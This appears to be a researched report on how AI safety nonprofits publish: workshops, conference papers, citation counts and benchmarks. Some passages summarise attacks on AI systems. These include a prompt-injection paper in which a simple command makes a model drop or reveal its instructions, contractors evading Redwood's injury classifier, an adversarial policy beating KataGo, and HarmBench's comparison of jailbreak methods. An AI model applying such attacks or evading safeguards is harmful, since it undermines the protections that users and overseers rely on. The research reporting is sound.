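Non-archival status matters a great deal to a small nonprofit, which can get quick feedback in December and still submit the same paper to a main conference the following year. Some safety workshops, however, publish permanently. SafeAI, a workshop series at AAAI, put its 2023 papers in an online series from which nobody can remove them. Its organisers compared this to arXiv, but authors who also want to submit to a conference have to check whether it counts the paper as already published.

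### What became of the papers

On the day of the workshop, the newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* summarised fifteen of the papers it found most interesting. About half concerned two topics that machine learning researchers had studied for years: inputs unlike the training data and attacks on networks. Others were closer to alignment, and their later histories differ widely.

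Two of the workshop's papers soon appeared at a main conference. One, from Redwood Research, explained how a small language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The researchers identified 26 of the model's components that together detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" gave a formula for predicting how a network's performance changes as the network grows. Its co-author David Krueger soon began urging safety researchers to write for machine learning venues.

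ICLR accepted both papers for 2023, but the workshop had little to do with that. ICLR's deadline was 28 September, two days before the workshop's, so the papers were already submitted to ICLR when the workshop's reviewers received them. The workshop gave the papers an audience several weeks before ICLR announced its decisions. The Redwood paper has since received hundreds of citations, nearly all to the preprint or the ICLR version.

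Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford changed their paper more after the workshop. They argued against the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising some reward. One of their counterexamples was the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. This goal depends on what the system *could* do, while an ordinary reward depends only on what it does. The workshop version was titled "The Reward Hypothesis Is False". In 2023 the conference UAI published a fuller version as "On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks". The new title is less memorable but more precise about which goals cause the problem.

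Other papers never moved on to a main conference. A group based mostly at ETH Zurich reverse-engineered the undocumented safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They found that it compared each image with 17 hidden concepts, all of them sexual, and let through violence and gore. Researchers have cited this paper hundreds of times, and "Ignore Previous Prompt" at least as often. "Ignore Previous Prompt", by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro of the software company AE Studio, showed that a user could make a language model abandon its instructions or reveal them by typing a simple command. It won one of the workshop's best paper awards. ChatGPT had come out nine days before the workshop, and users were already circumventing its safety training in the same way, so Perez and Ribeiro would have lost much of their lead by waiting for a main conference.

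A team at New York University tested debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and reported a negative result, which is often hard to publish. People answered hard questions about a text after reading arguments for two competing answers, followed by a round of counter-arguments. They did no better than people who saw no arguments. The paper attracted far fewer citations than the other two, but it was useful to people working on the same problem. In 2024 a team that included one of its authors, Samuel Bowman, found that debates between stronger language models raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88%. The workshop result, though sound for the form of debate it tested, therefore did not hold for debate in general. The 2024 paper won a best paper award at ICML.

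Of these six papers, only Redwood's came from an independent alignment nonprofit. Four came mainly from universities and one from a company. Six papers that drew attention can't establish the proportions for the whole workshop, but this mix is what one would expect if the organisers succeeded in reaching established researchers. Steinhardt, one of the organisers, also co-wrote the Redwood paper. NeurIPS barred organisers from assessing submissions from their own institutions, which limits such conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them in a field where most people know one another.

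### Safety workshops after 2022

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now lists the workshop among its past projects and lists no later edition. Other organisers have since held workshops on parts of the same subject. Krueger, Bowman and others organised one on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS in 2023, and it returned in 2024. Its programme combined research on bias and fairness with research on alignment. In 2024, NeurIPS also had a workshop on safe generative AI, and ICML had one on the "next generation" of AI safety. ICLR had one on building trust in language models in 2025.

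Mechanistic interpretability got its own workshop at ICML in 2024. Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, who had turned the grokking post into a conference paper two years earlier, helped organise it. A University of Chicago team won the top prize for a paper on how language models represent categories, which ICLR then chose for an oral presentation in 2025. The subject, which Nanda had first written up for a forum, now attracted strong academic groups that did not need a forum to find readers. The workshop moved to NeurIPS in 2025.

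NeurIPS accepted 59% of workshop proposals in 2022 but only 22% in 2026. A nonprofit that wants to start a workshop on a neglected safety topic now competes with more than four times as many proposals, although one that only wants to present a paper has more workshops to choose from.

### Newcomers, certification and separation

The main argument for safety workshops is that they draw new people into the field, but little is known about how well they do this. A cost-benefit model built for the Center for AI Safety estimated that the 2022 workshop did far more for safety research per dollar than paying a scientist directly. The estimate depended on practitioners' guesses about how far the workshop would shift participants' later research, which the modellers acknowledged was not a robust method. They recommended comparing participants' research before and after such an event with that of similar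 people who had not taken part. They also estimated that the workshop could have achieved about 70% of its benefit for a third of the cost by offering $75,000 less in prizes.

There is better evidence that workshops help people already working on safety. Perez and Ribeiro had no university post, and a NeurIPS workshop let their paper appear under a recognised name within weeks. But the name can mislead, because workshops commonly accept more than half of their submissions, and someone outside machine learning may not notice the difference between "NeurIPS" and "NeurIPS workshop" on a list of publications. Acceptance shows that a few reviewers found a paper relevant and not obviously wrong, but they may not have checked the proofs or rerun the experiments. Funders who treat a workshop paper as equivalent to a main-conference paper will overrate it.

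Critics also worry that workshops keep safety research apart from the main programme. NeurIPS's rules encourage this to some extent. Sedghi and colleagues told organisers that papers from the main conference should not appear in workshops, even as part of an invited talk. The strongest safety papers at NeurIPS in a given year were therefore presented outside the safety workshop, and people who attended only the workshop missed them. But the workshop did not keep good papers out of main conferences, as the two that went on to ICLR show. The greater risk is to researchers who stop at the workshop because it is easier, and never learn what a main conference's referees would have asked them to fix.

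## Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the move to main conferences after 2022

By the summer of 2023, Redwood Research and FAR.AI had papers in the main programmes of machine learning conferences. Redwood began by reporting its work on the Alignment Forum and continued to do so. FAR.AI, founded in July 2022 by people from university research, wrote for conferences from the beginning.

### Redwood's injury classifier

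In its first large project, Redwood tried to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting hurt. Some future AI systems may be able to cause a catastrophe with a single mistake, so their makers will need ways to eliminate even very rare failures. Redwood practised on fictional injuries because ordinary people can recognise them.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used one language model to continue short pieces of fan fiction and another, the classifier, to block any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds, and after each round they added the new examples to its training data:

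1. Contractors wrote passages by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

The training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13, and contractors without it needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The training made no difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. Both versions were very cautious and rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

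NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main conference in 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood on later work, had the impression that the referees most liked the use of human judgement, rather than a mathematical formula, to determine what counted as a failure. As he remembered it, Redwood had made this choice somewhat arbitrarily. It cared more about letting attackers write anything they liked, whereas most earlier research allowed only small changes to an input.

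Redwood judged the project more harshly than the referees did. In September 2022, more than two months before the conference met, Daniel Ziegler posted *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that the project had fallen "well short" of its aim and that Redwood's original forum post about it had been too positive. The system still failed on randomly chosen stories, and adversarial training had not made those failures rarer. A colleague using the rewriting tool had needed about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks.

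Outside critics argued in 2023 that the failure was predictable. Machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences with little success, and the critics thought Redwood would have saved time and money by reading more of this work or talking to the people who did it. Steinhardt disagreed with the criticism of Redwood's choice of problem, since people had also told him that many of his most successful projects would fail. But he thought Redwood should have recognised sooner that its approach wasn't working. In a follow-up project, the team lost a few weeks to a difficulty that specialists already knew about.

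The paper's acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the project succeeded as safety research. But the referees had no reason to reject it over the project's shortcomings as safety research, because its only claim was that attacks had become slower to find, and its measurements support that.

### The GPT-2 circuit and its referees

Redwood's second conference paper was the mechanistic interpretability study that it also presented at the 2022 safety workshop. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the last word of the sentence about John giving someone a drink. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The researchers wanted to find out which heads lead it to "Mary" and what each one does.

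They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signal along one connection with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, that connection mattered. This led them first to three heads that copy names into the output. Tests showed that these heads copy names in general, each doing so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Further patching showed which heads steer the copying heads away from "John", and which detect that "John" has already appeared.

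"Interpretability in the Wild" identified 26 attention heads, some of which behaved in surprising ways. A few backup heads do little until researchers disable the main copying heads, and then they do the copying instead. Other heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. The backup heads are a problem for anyone who studies a model by disabling its components, because disabling one can change what the others do.

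When the researchers replaced the activity of all but the 26 heads with averages, the model retained 87% of its preference for the right name. The explanation failed their hardest test of whether they had found every relevant head, but it led to a correct prediction. Because the mechanism picks out the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary again in an extra sentence should disrupt it. Such sentences raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%.

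ICLR posts its referees' reports on a public website, OpenReview. One referee noticed that the paper misdescribed its task as completing the sentence with "Mary", when it measured only whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. The same referee questioned the use of an average preference, because large errors on individual sentences can cancel out. The conference's chairs accepted the paper and asked for a more critical discussion of its limitations and changes to several overstated claims.

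A researcher who helped the authors reply thought the referee was right on these points. The experience and the reviews of the injury paper improved the researcher's opinion of academic peer review. Another reader considered the interpretability paper among the best work of its kind in 2022, but found it hard to read and guessed that conforming to peer review had made it worse.

Academics took up the paper quickly. *Circuit Discovery*, a teaching page from Bau Lab, a university lab, uses the paper as a main example and notes that its first author was a Harvard freshman. Researchers were still using the paper's task in 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studied why GPT-2 small sometimes gets the answer wrong.

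### Causal scrubbing, which stayed on the forum

The work on GPT-2 also led Redwood to a stricter way of testing such explanations, which it published only as a series of forum posts in December 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that any explanation of a network implies that some of its internal activity doesn't matter. For example, if a certain head passes on only the position of the repeated name, then replacing its activity with its activity on a sentence about different people and objects shouldn't change the network's behavior, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. The tester makes all the replacements that the explanation permits and checks whether the network behaves as before.

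Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, applied the test to the paper's explanation and reported the results in a forum comment. The model kept about 50% of its preference for the right name in a lenient version of the test and 22% in a stricter one, and the results varied greatly from sentence to sentence. This showed that the explanation was missing something important. The referees could hardly have known this, since the test did not exist when the authors submitted the paper.

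Causal scrubbing reached academics anyway. Geiger and his co-authors (2025) included it, under Redwood's name for it, in a general mathematical theory of interpretability methods in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This clearly shows that a sound idea can be noticed without peer review, although many of the people who read about causal scrubbing probably already knew the GPT-2 paper.

The critics who wrote about Redwood in 2023 thought it relied on the forum too much. They counted only two conference papers, although Redwood had received about $21 million, a third of it for running a shared office. As they understood it, Redwood did much of its research to decide what to work on next and didn't think writing it up for outsiders was worth the time. The critics replied that writing up takes perhaps 10–20% of a project's time and is useful even within the organisation. Some of them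 had seen Redwood's unpublished work and thought it generally weaker than the published work. If they were right, Redwood was choosing its better work to publish, and the lack of a suitable venue had little to do with why the rest went unpublished.

### FAR.AI's attack on Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), FAR.AI's best-known early paper, showed that a program far better than any human at the board game Go could lose to an opponent that amateurs beat easily. The researchers, from FAR.AI, MIT, Berkeley and McGill, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

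Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned KataGo's particular weaknesses. When planning its moves, the attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first faced early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

An early version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. The paper's first attacker beat the Go program KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while its territory still contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them, but under the computer rules they stayed, and KataGo got no points for that area. A commenter on LessWrong objected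 that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, but later called the situation less clear-cut. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so the loss was real, but it is weak evidence that KataGo misunderstands Go.

The conference version answers this objection. Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, and their first attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new one, which found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo usually remains over 99% sure of winning until just before the capture. This works under any normal rules. The new attacker also beat the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

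| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helps, but searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

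The method is also simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the method to beat several other programs. The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

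KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the old attacker had almost stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against a version of the new KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. In a later paper, accepted at the 2025 AAAI conference, FAR.AI researchers tested three further defences, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them.

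ICML accepted the paper on attacking Go-playing AIs for its 2023 conference. Outsiders had already confirmed the main result, which is unusual for a machine learning paper, and anyone who plays Go can follow the games. The paper also did not rely on assumptions about future AI, so a referee who thought extinction risk far-fetched could still judge it.

### The two records compared

The table lists the papers above together with some later acceptances, and is not a complete record of either organisation.

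| Year | Redwood Research | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Forum posts | Not yet founded |
| 2022 | Injury classifier (NeurIPS); GPT-2 circuit (workshop); causal scrubbing (forum) | First Go attack (workshop) |
| 2023 | GPT-2 circuit (ICLR) | Second Go attack (ICML) |
| 2024 | "AI Control" (ICML); "Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" (NeurIPS) | "Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" (ICLR) |

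FAR.AI reported 13 academic papers in roughly its first year and a half, by which time it had grown to 12 full-time staff. Redwood published fewer papers and continued to use the forum heavily. David Krueger, who had urged safety researchers to publish in machine learning venues, co-wrote Redwood's 2024 paper on password-locked models. The paper tested whether further training can bring out a model's hidden abilities.

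### Safety papers at the main conferences, 2019 to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, which collected all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety research. Papers about other topics, such as fairness, factual accuracy or general capabilities, did not count as safety research.

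| Year | Safety research as a share of all papers | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The figures for 2026 cover only ICLR and ICML, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so adding NeurIPS may not change the percentage much. It is less certain which papers should count as safety research rather than as work in neighbouring subjects. The tracker includes 457 papers on "alignment training", which companies also use to make ordinary products more helpful. Some authors may also have started calling similar work safety research once the term became popular.

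The tracker's makers searched the full texts of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found a connection to at least one of these in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available (16%). The 2019 percentage is based on only nine papers, but most of the growth in safety papers clearly came from outside these groups. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall in share.

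These 150 papers are not all from nonprofits. The list also includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and a university paper can qualify because Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Over all years, the list's makers credited MATS (48), Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42) with the most papers as lead organisations, though they credited Mila more generously than the companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

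Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Several topics that matter to nonprofits are nearly absent: AI control has 9 papers, strategy and forecasting 8, model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) 5, and AI welfare 2. Agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, has 27. The tracker includes only accepted papers, so it can't show whether referees rejected work on the rare topics. Each paper is also listed under only one topic, so some work on control may appear under monitoring or safeguards. Much of the research on the rare topics is recent or was never submitted.

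### Why nonprofits turned to conferences

One explanation is that researchers finally had capable models to experiment on. This fits the overall growth well, since the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, about as soon as new projects could get through review after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It fits the early nonprofit papers less well, because GPT-2 and KataGo had been public since 2019, and Redwood and FAR.AI could have done similar studies sooner if they had existed. The first change was that new organisations chose to experiment on neural networks, while MIRI had mostly proved theorems.

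Academic training explains more of FAR.AI's record. Adam Gleave, its co-founder, had published an earlier attack of this kind at ICLR in 2020, while a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the Go paper built directly on its method. Two of his co-authors, Stuart Russell and Sergey Levine, were Berkeley professors. Redwood had few experienced machine learning researchers on its staff, as its critics complained, but it worked with people who had that experience. Steinhardt co-wrote Redwood's GPT-2 paper, and Lawrence Chan, a Berkeley doctoral student, worked on the injury classifier. Steinhardt and Chan also helped turn Neel Nanda's grokking post into a conference paper. Much of the early nonprofit work that reached main conferences thus involved a few people who knew what referees expected.

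There is less evidence that funders demanded papers. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had almost no publications, and another $10 million in 2022. Redwood's critics thought it had little need to publish for its main funder, whose staff worked in the same building and already knew its plans. In 2023 Krueger was still proposing that funders reward publication, which suggests that they did not generally do so. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 cost Redwood a promised $6.6 million and may have made it more important to impress other donors, but Redwood had already submitted its first two conference papers by then. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 safety papers, according to the tracker, but it may have supported that research without asking for publication.

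Recruitment and credibility are plausible motives, though they have mostly been described as potential benefits. The critics advised Redwood to publish more to attract senior researchers, because they thought it was recruiting almost entirely from effective altruism. FAR.AI had a more obvious reason to seek credibility with machine learning researchers. Wang and colleagues ended their paper by urging the whole field to invest in making AI systems robust, and most of the people they needed to persuade read conference papers and had never visited the Alignment Forum.

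## Why benchmarks, datasets and open models are cited most

The most cited work connected with safety nonprofits consists mostly of tools, such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), collections of training text, and downloadable models. The conference papers from Redwood Research and FAR.AI, by contrast, report findings. Academic convention requires researchers to cite the paper that introduced any tool they use, whatever their own work is about.

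The best-known examples come from two groups. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety helped create four widely used benchmarks, the first before the center existed. EleutherAI produced a dataset, a testing program and a family of language models.

| Tool | Size | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 questions | ICLR, 2021 |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful tasks | ICML, 2024 |
| WMDP | 3,668 questions | ICML, 2024 |
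| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | *Nature*, 2026 |
| The Pile | 825 gibibytes of English text (about 886 gigabytes) | Preprint, 2021 |
| Pythia | 16 language models | ICML, 2023 |
| Evaluation Harness | Software for running benchmarks | Preprint, 2024 |

### How a tool collects citations

MMLU tests how much a language model knows. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) as a harder test, because models were reaching human scores on existing ones within about a year. Students gathered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing exams. One mathematics question asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps (the answer is 40). Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The largest version of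 GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%.

A computer can mark MMLU, and the result is a single percentage that is easy to compare with the scores of rival models. Developers who want to make that comparison have to run the test, and then they cite it.

EleutherAI's tools attract citations in a similar way. Its volunteers wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 and needed text to train it on. They collected their own because they considered the average text in Common Crawl, a free copy of much of the web, an "abject horror". *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 sources, many of them academic or professional. Models trained on it did better on all 22 than models trained on the web data.

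EleutherAI later used the Pile to train the models in *Pythia* (2023), which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained models of different sizes on the text in the same order and saved 154 partly trained versions of each. Researchers can therefore see when a bias or an ability appears during training, and whether it appears sooner in larger models.

The Evaluation Harness runs benchmarks on a model in a standard way. Without such a program, two teams may get different scores for the same model because they phrased the questions differently. EleutherAI's *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this problem. Some researchers cite that paper and others cite the software, so the harness's citations are split between two entries.

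A single experiment can use several of these tools. Someone who tests a Pythia model on MMLU with the Evaluation Harness should cite all three, and will probably also cite the Pile when describing how EleutherAI trained the model. *Hidden Holes* (2024), which applies the mathematics of shapes to language models and isn't about safety, cites both Pythia and the Pile.

### Benchmarks for dangerous behaviour and knowledge

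HarmBench and WMDP are more closely connected with the Center for AI Safety's mission. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to provide a fair way to compare attacks that trick language models into helping with something harmful. Earlier papers had used different requests and different rules for deciding whether an attack had worked. HarmBench supplies a fixed set of tasks in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and a model that judges whether a response carries out the task. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this model's judgments match people's about as well as GPT-4's do. The first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models.

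*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. About 1,990 questions concern cybersecurity, 1,270 biology and 408 chemistry. Researchers use them mainly to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses dangerous knowledge and keeps the rest. Ideally, the model's WMDP score falls to 25%, the score from guessing, while its MMLU score stays the same. Unlearning papers that use WMDP therefore usually cite MMLU too.

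Some uses of a benchmark don't appear in citation counts. The American and British AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Such a test may matter more for safety than dozens of academic citations, but it adds to the count only if an indexed report cites the benchmark.

### *Humanity's Last Exam* and its publication in *Nature*

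Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder successor to MMLU. The Center for AI Safety made it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues posted the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers tried each question on leading models and kept only those that the models got wrong. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions, and expert reviewers reduced these to 2,500.

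The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. This was an unusually effective way to involve academics with no previous connection to AI safety, but it means co-authorship of the paper is not evidence that someone shares the center's concerns.

*Nature* published the work online on 28 January 2026 under a plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The journal had received the manuscript in May 2025 and accepted it in November. The models available when the benchmark came out scored at most about 8%, partly because the organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer. The published version also included GPT-5, which scored 25.3%.

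### Saturated benchmarks still attract citations

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a group that included a researcher from EleutherAI, proposed a way to measure this. Let *s*₁ be the best model's score, *s*₅ the fifth best, and *n* the number of questions. They first estimated the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores:

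SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

The saturation index uses √*n* in place of *n* so that very large tests do not dominate the results. The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and it approaches 1 as the top scores converge.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test with 14,079 questions, the size of MMLU's main test set. If the fifth-best model scores 90%, the saturation index is about 0.75, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is below 0.001. They applied the index to 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

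MMLU has become too easy for the best models. Several score above 90%, higher than the original estimate for experts. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did not report MMLU scores, and that developers now prefer harder tests such as HLE. Akhtar and colleagues gave HLE a low saturation index of 0.22, but leaderboards change quickly, so this rating may not last.

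The center's two safety benchmarks can remain useful even after models do well on them. Unlearning aims to lower a model's score on WMDP, so researchers can still use the test to compare unlearning methods after capable models have mastered its questions. A model's result on HarmBench depends on the attack, so a model that resists every known attack may fail against a new one.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that heavily cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they took age into account, since an older benchmark has had more time both to collect citations and to become saturated. Researchers continue to cite saturated benchmarks, partly because many work with small models that still score poorly on MMLU.

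### Eight papers that cite MMLU

A few of the papers that cite MMLU show how little most of its users need to care about alignment. Four of the eight considered here have nothing to do with safety:

- *UL2* (2022) describes a new way of training language models and reports a score of 39.2%.
- *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) examines how much benchmark scores vary.
- *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* looks at how developers in India test their models.
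- *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weighs up which benchmarks are informative for financial firms.

Three of the papers are about safety. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) offers tools for checking whether further training has made a model less safe, and uses MMLU to measure general ability. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses MMLU to check whether a model keeps its ordinary knowledge after unlearning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, lists MMLU among well-known benchmarks.

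The remaining paper is harder to classify. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) investigates how Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, chooses between the answers A, B, C and D, using MMLU as a convenient source of multiple-choice questions. Some people do such research to make AI safer, while others mainly want to know how neural networks work.

These eight papers came from a search rather than a random sample, so they can't show that half of all citations to MMLU come from outside safety research. The reasons for the citations are more informative than the proportions. None of the papers cites MMLU for an idea about alignment, and three of the four from 2026 mention it while discussing benchmarks that have become too easy.

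MMLU had some connection with alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues included moral questions from one of their earlier datasets, and they were concerned that models did badly on law and morality, because future models would need to understand what is legal and ethical. But a developer can report one average score for all 57 subjects without noticing this concern.

HLE also has users in many fields. *Biomni*, a paper on an AI assistant for biomedical research, tested the assistant on 52 of the benchmark's biology and medicine questions. *SCOPE* (2025) used HLE in research on making AI agents more effective. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites HLE partly as an example of a common fault. The benchmark's main score gives no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing. Citation counts do not distinguish this serious engagement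 with the benchmark's design from a line in a table of scores.

### Most benchmarks do not become standard

Publishing a benchmark may not by itself bring a nonprofit more citations. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 31 safety benchmarks for language models with 382 other papers on the same three subjects: jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and hallucination. They found no significant difference in total citations or in citations per day, though the benchmarks did receive more stars on GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

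The comparison papers came from lists of well-known safety research, so benchmarks might do better against average papers. The study also covers only the two years after ChatGPT's release. Even so, it suggests that benchmarks like MMLU are exceptions. A few become standard and collect thousands of citations, while others do no better than ordinary papers.

Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with an already prominent author or working code tended to have higher citation rates. The rank correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and its most prominent author's h-index (a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has written) was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Papers with code that ran had significantly more citations per day than papers whose code was not available, but tidier or better-maintained code made no measurable difference. Only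 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes.

Prominent authors may attract more attention for the same work or may produce better work, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Both could apply to the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks was well known for robustness research before he founded it, and a new nonprofit without such a researcher shouldn't expect its first benchmark to be cited as much as HarmBench.

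### Who gets the credit for MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues posted the MMLU paper in September 2020, about two years before the Center for AI Safety opened. Four of the seven authors listed Berkeley as their affiliation, and the other three listed Columbia, the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Citations are usually credited to the organisations named on a paper, so none of this paper's citations count towards a nonprofit.

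Lists differ in how they attribute research to organizations. TopSciNet's *Hendrycks, Dan* places Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety and gives him 8,451 citations as of 2025. Adding up researchers' citations by employer would therefore credit the center with work he did as a student. Gray Swan, an AI security company, lists the MMLU benchmark among its research.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page listed 47 papers in November 2026, of which 14 date from before 2022 and the oldest from 2016. MMLU isn't among them. The center may have left it out because it measures general ability, and the center says there that it avoids research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. However, the list includes HLE, under the label "Capability Benchmark".

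An organisation's citation count can depend more on the rule for assigning citations than on its research. The table shows how many citations the Center for AI Safety would receive under three rules if MMLU, WMDP and HLE had 1,000 each. The second rule, fractional counting, divides a paper's citations equally among all the organisations on it.

| Paper | Organisations on the paper | Full credit to each organisation | Fractional counting | Full credit to Hendrycks's present employer |
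|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| WMDP | 21 | 1,000 | 48 | 1,000 |
| HLE | More than 500 | 1,000 | Fewer than 2 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,000** | **About 50** | **3,000** |

Leaving MMLU out reduces the last total by a third, and the real reduction would probably be larger because MMLU is the oldest of the three. Full credit works oddly for HLE because every contributor's university can claim all its citations. Ankara University, for example, lists the paper as its own. Fractional counting gives too little credit to the center, which ran the project, by treating it like a university where one person wrote one question. If only the two organising bodies shared the credit, the center would get 500 citations.

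The Center for AI Safety also lends computing power to outside researchers. By the end of 2024, according to the center, they had used it for 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations. Those citations measure the usefulness of the center's computers and the quality of other people's research, so they don't belong in a total for its own papers.

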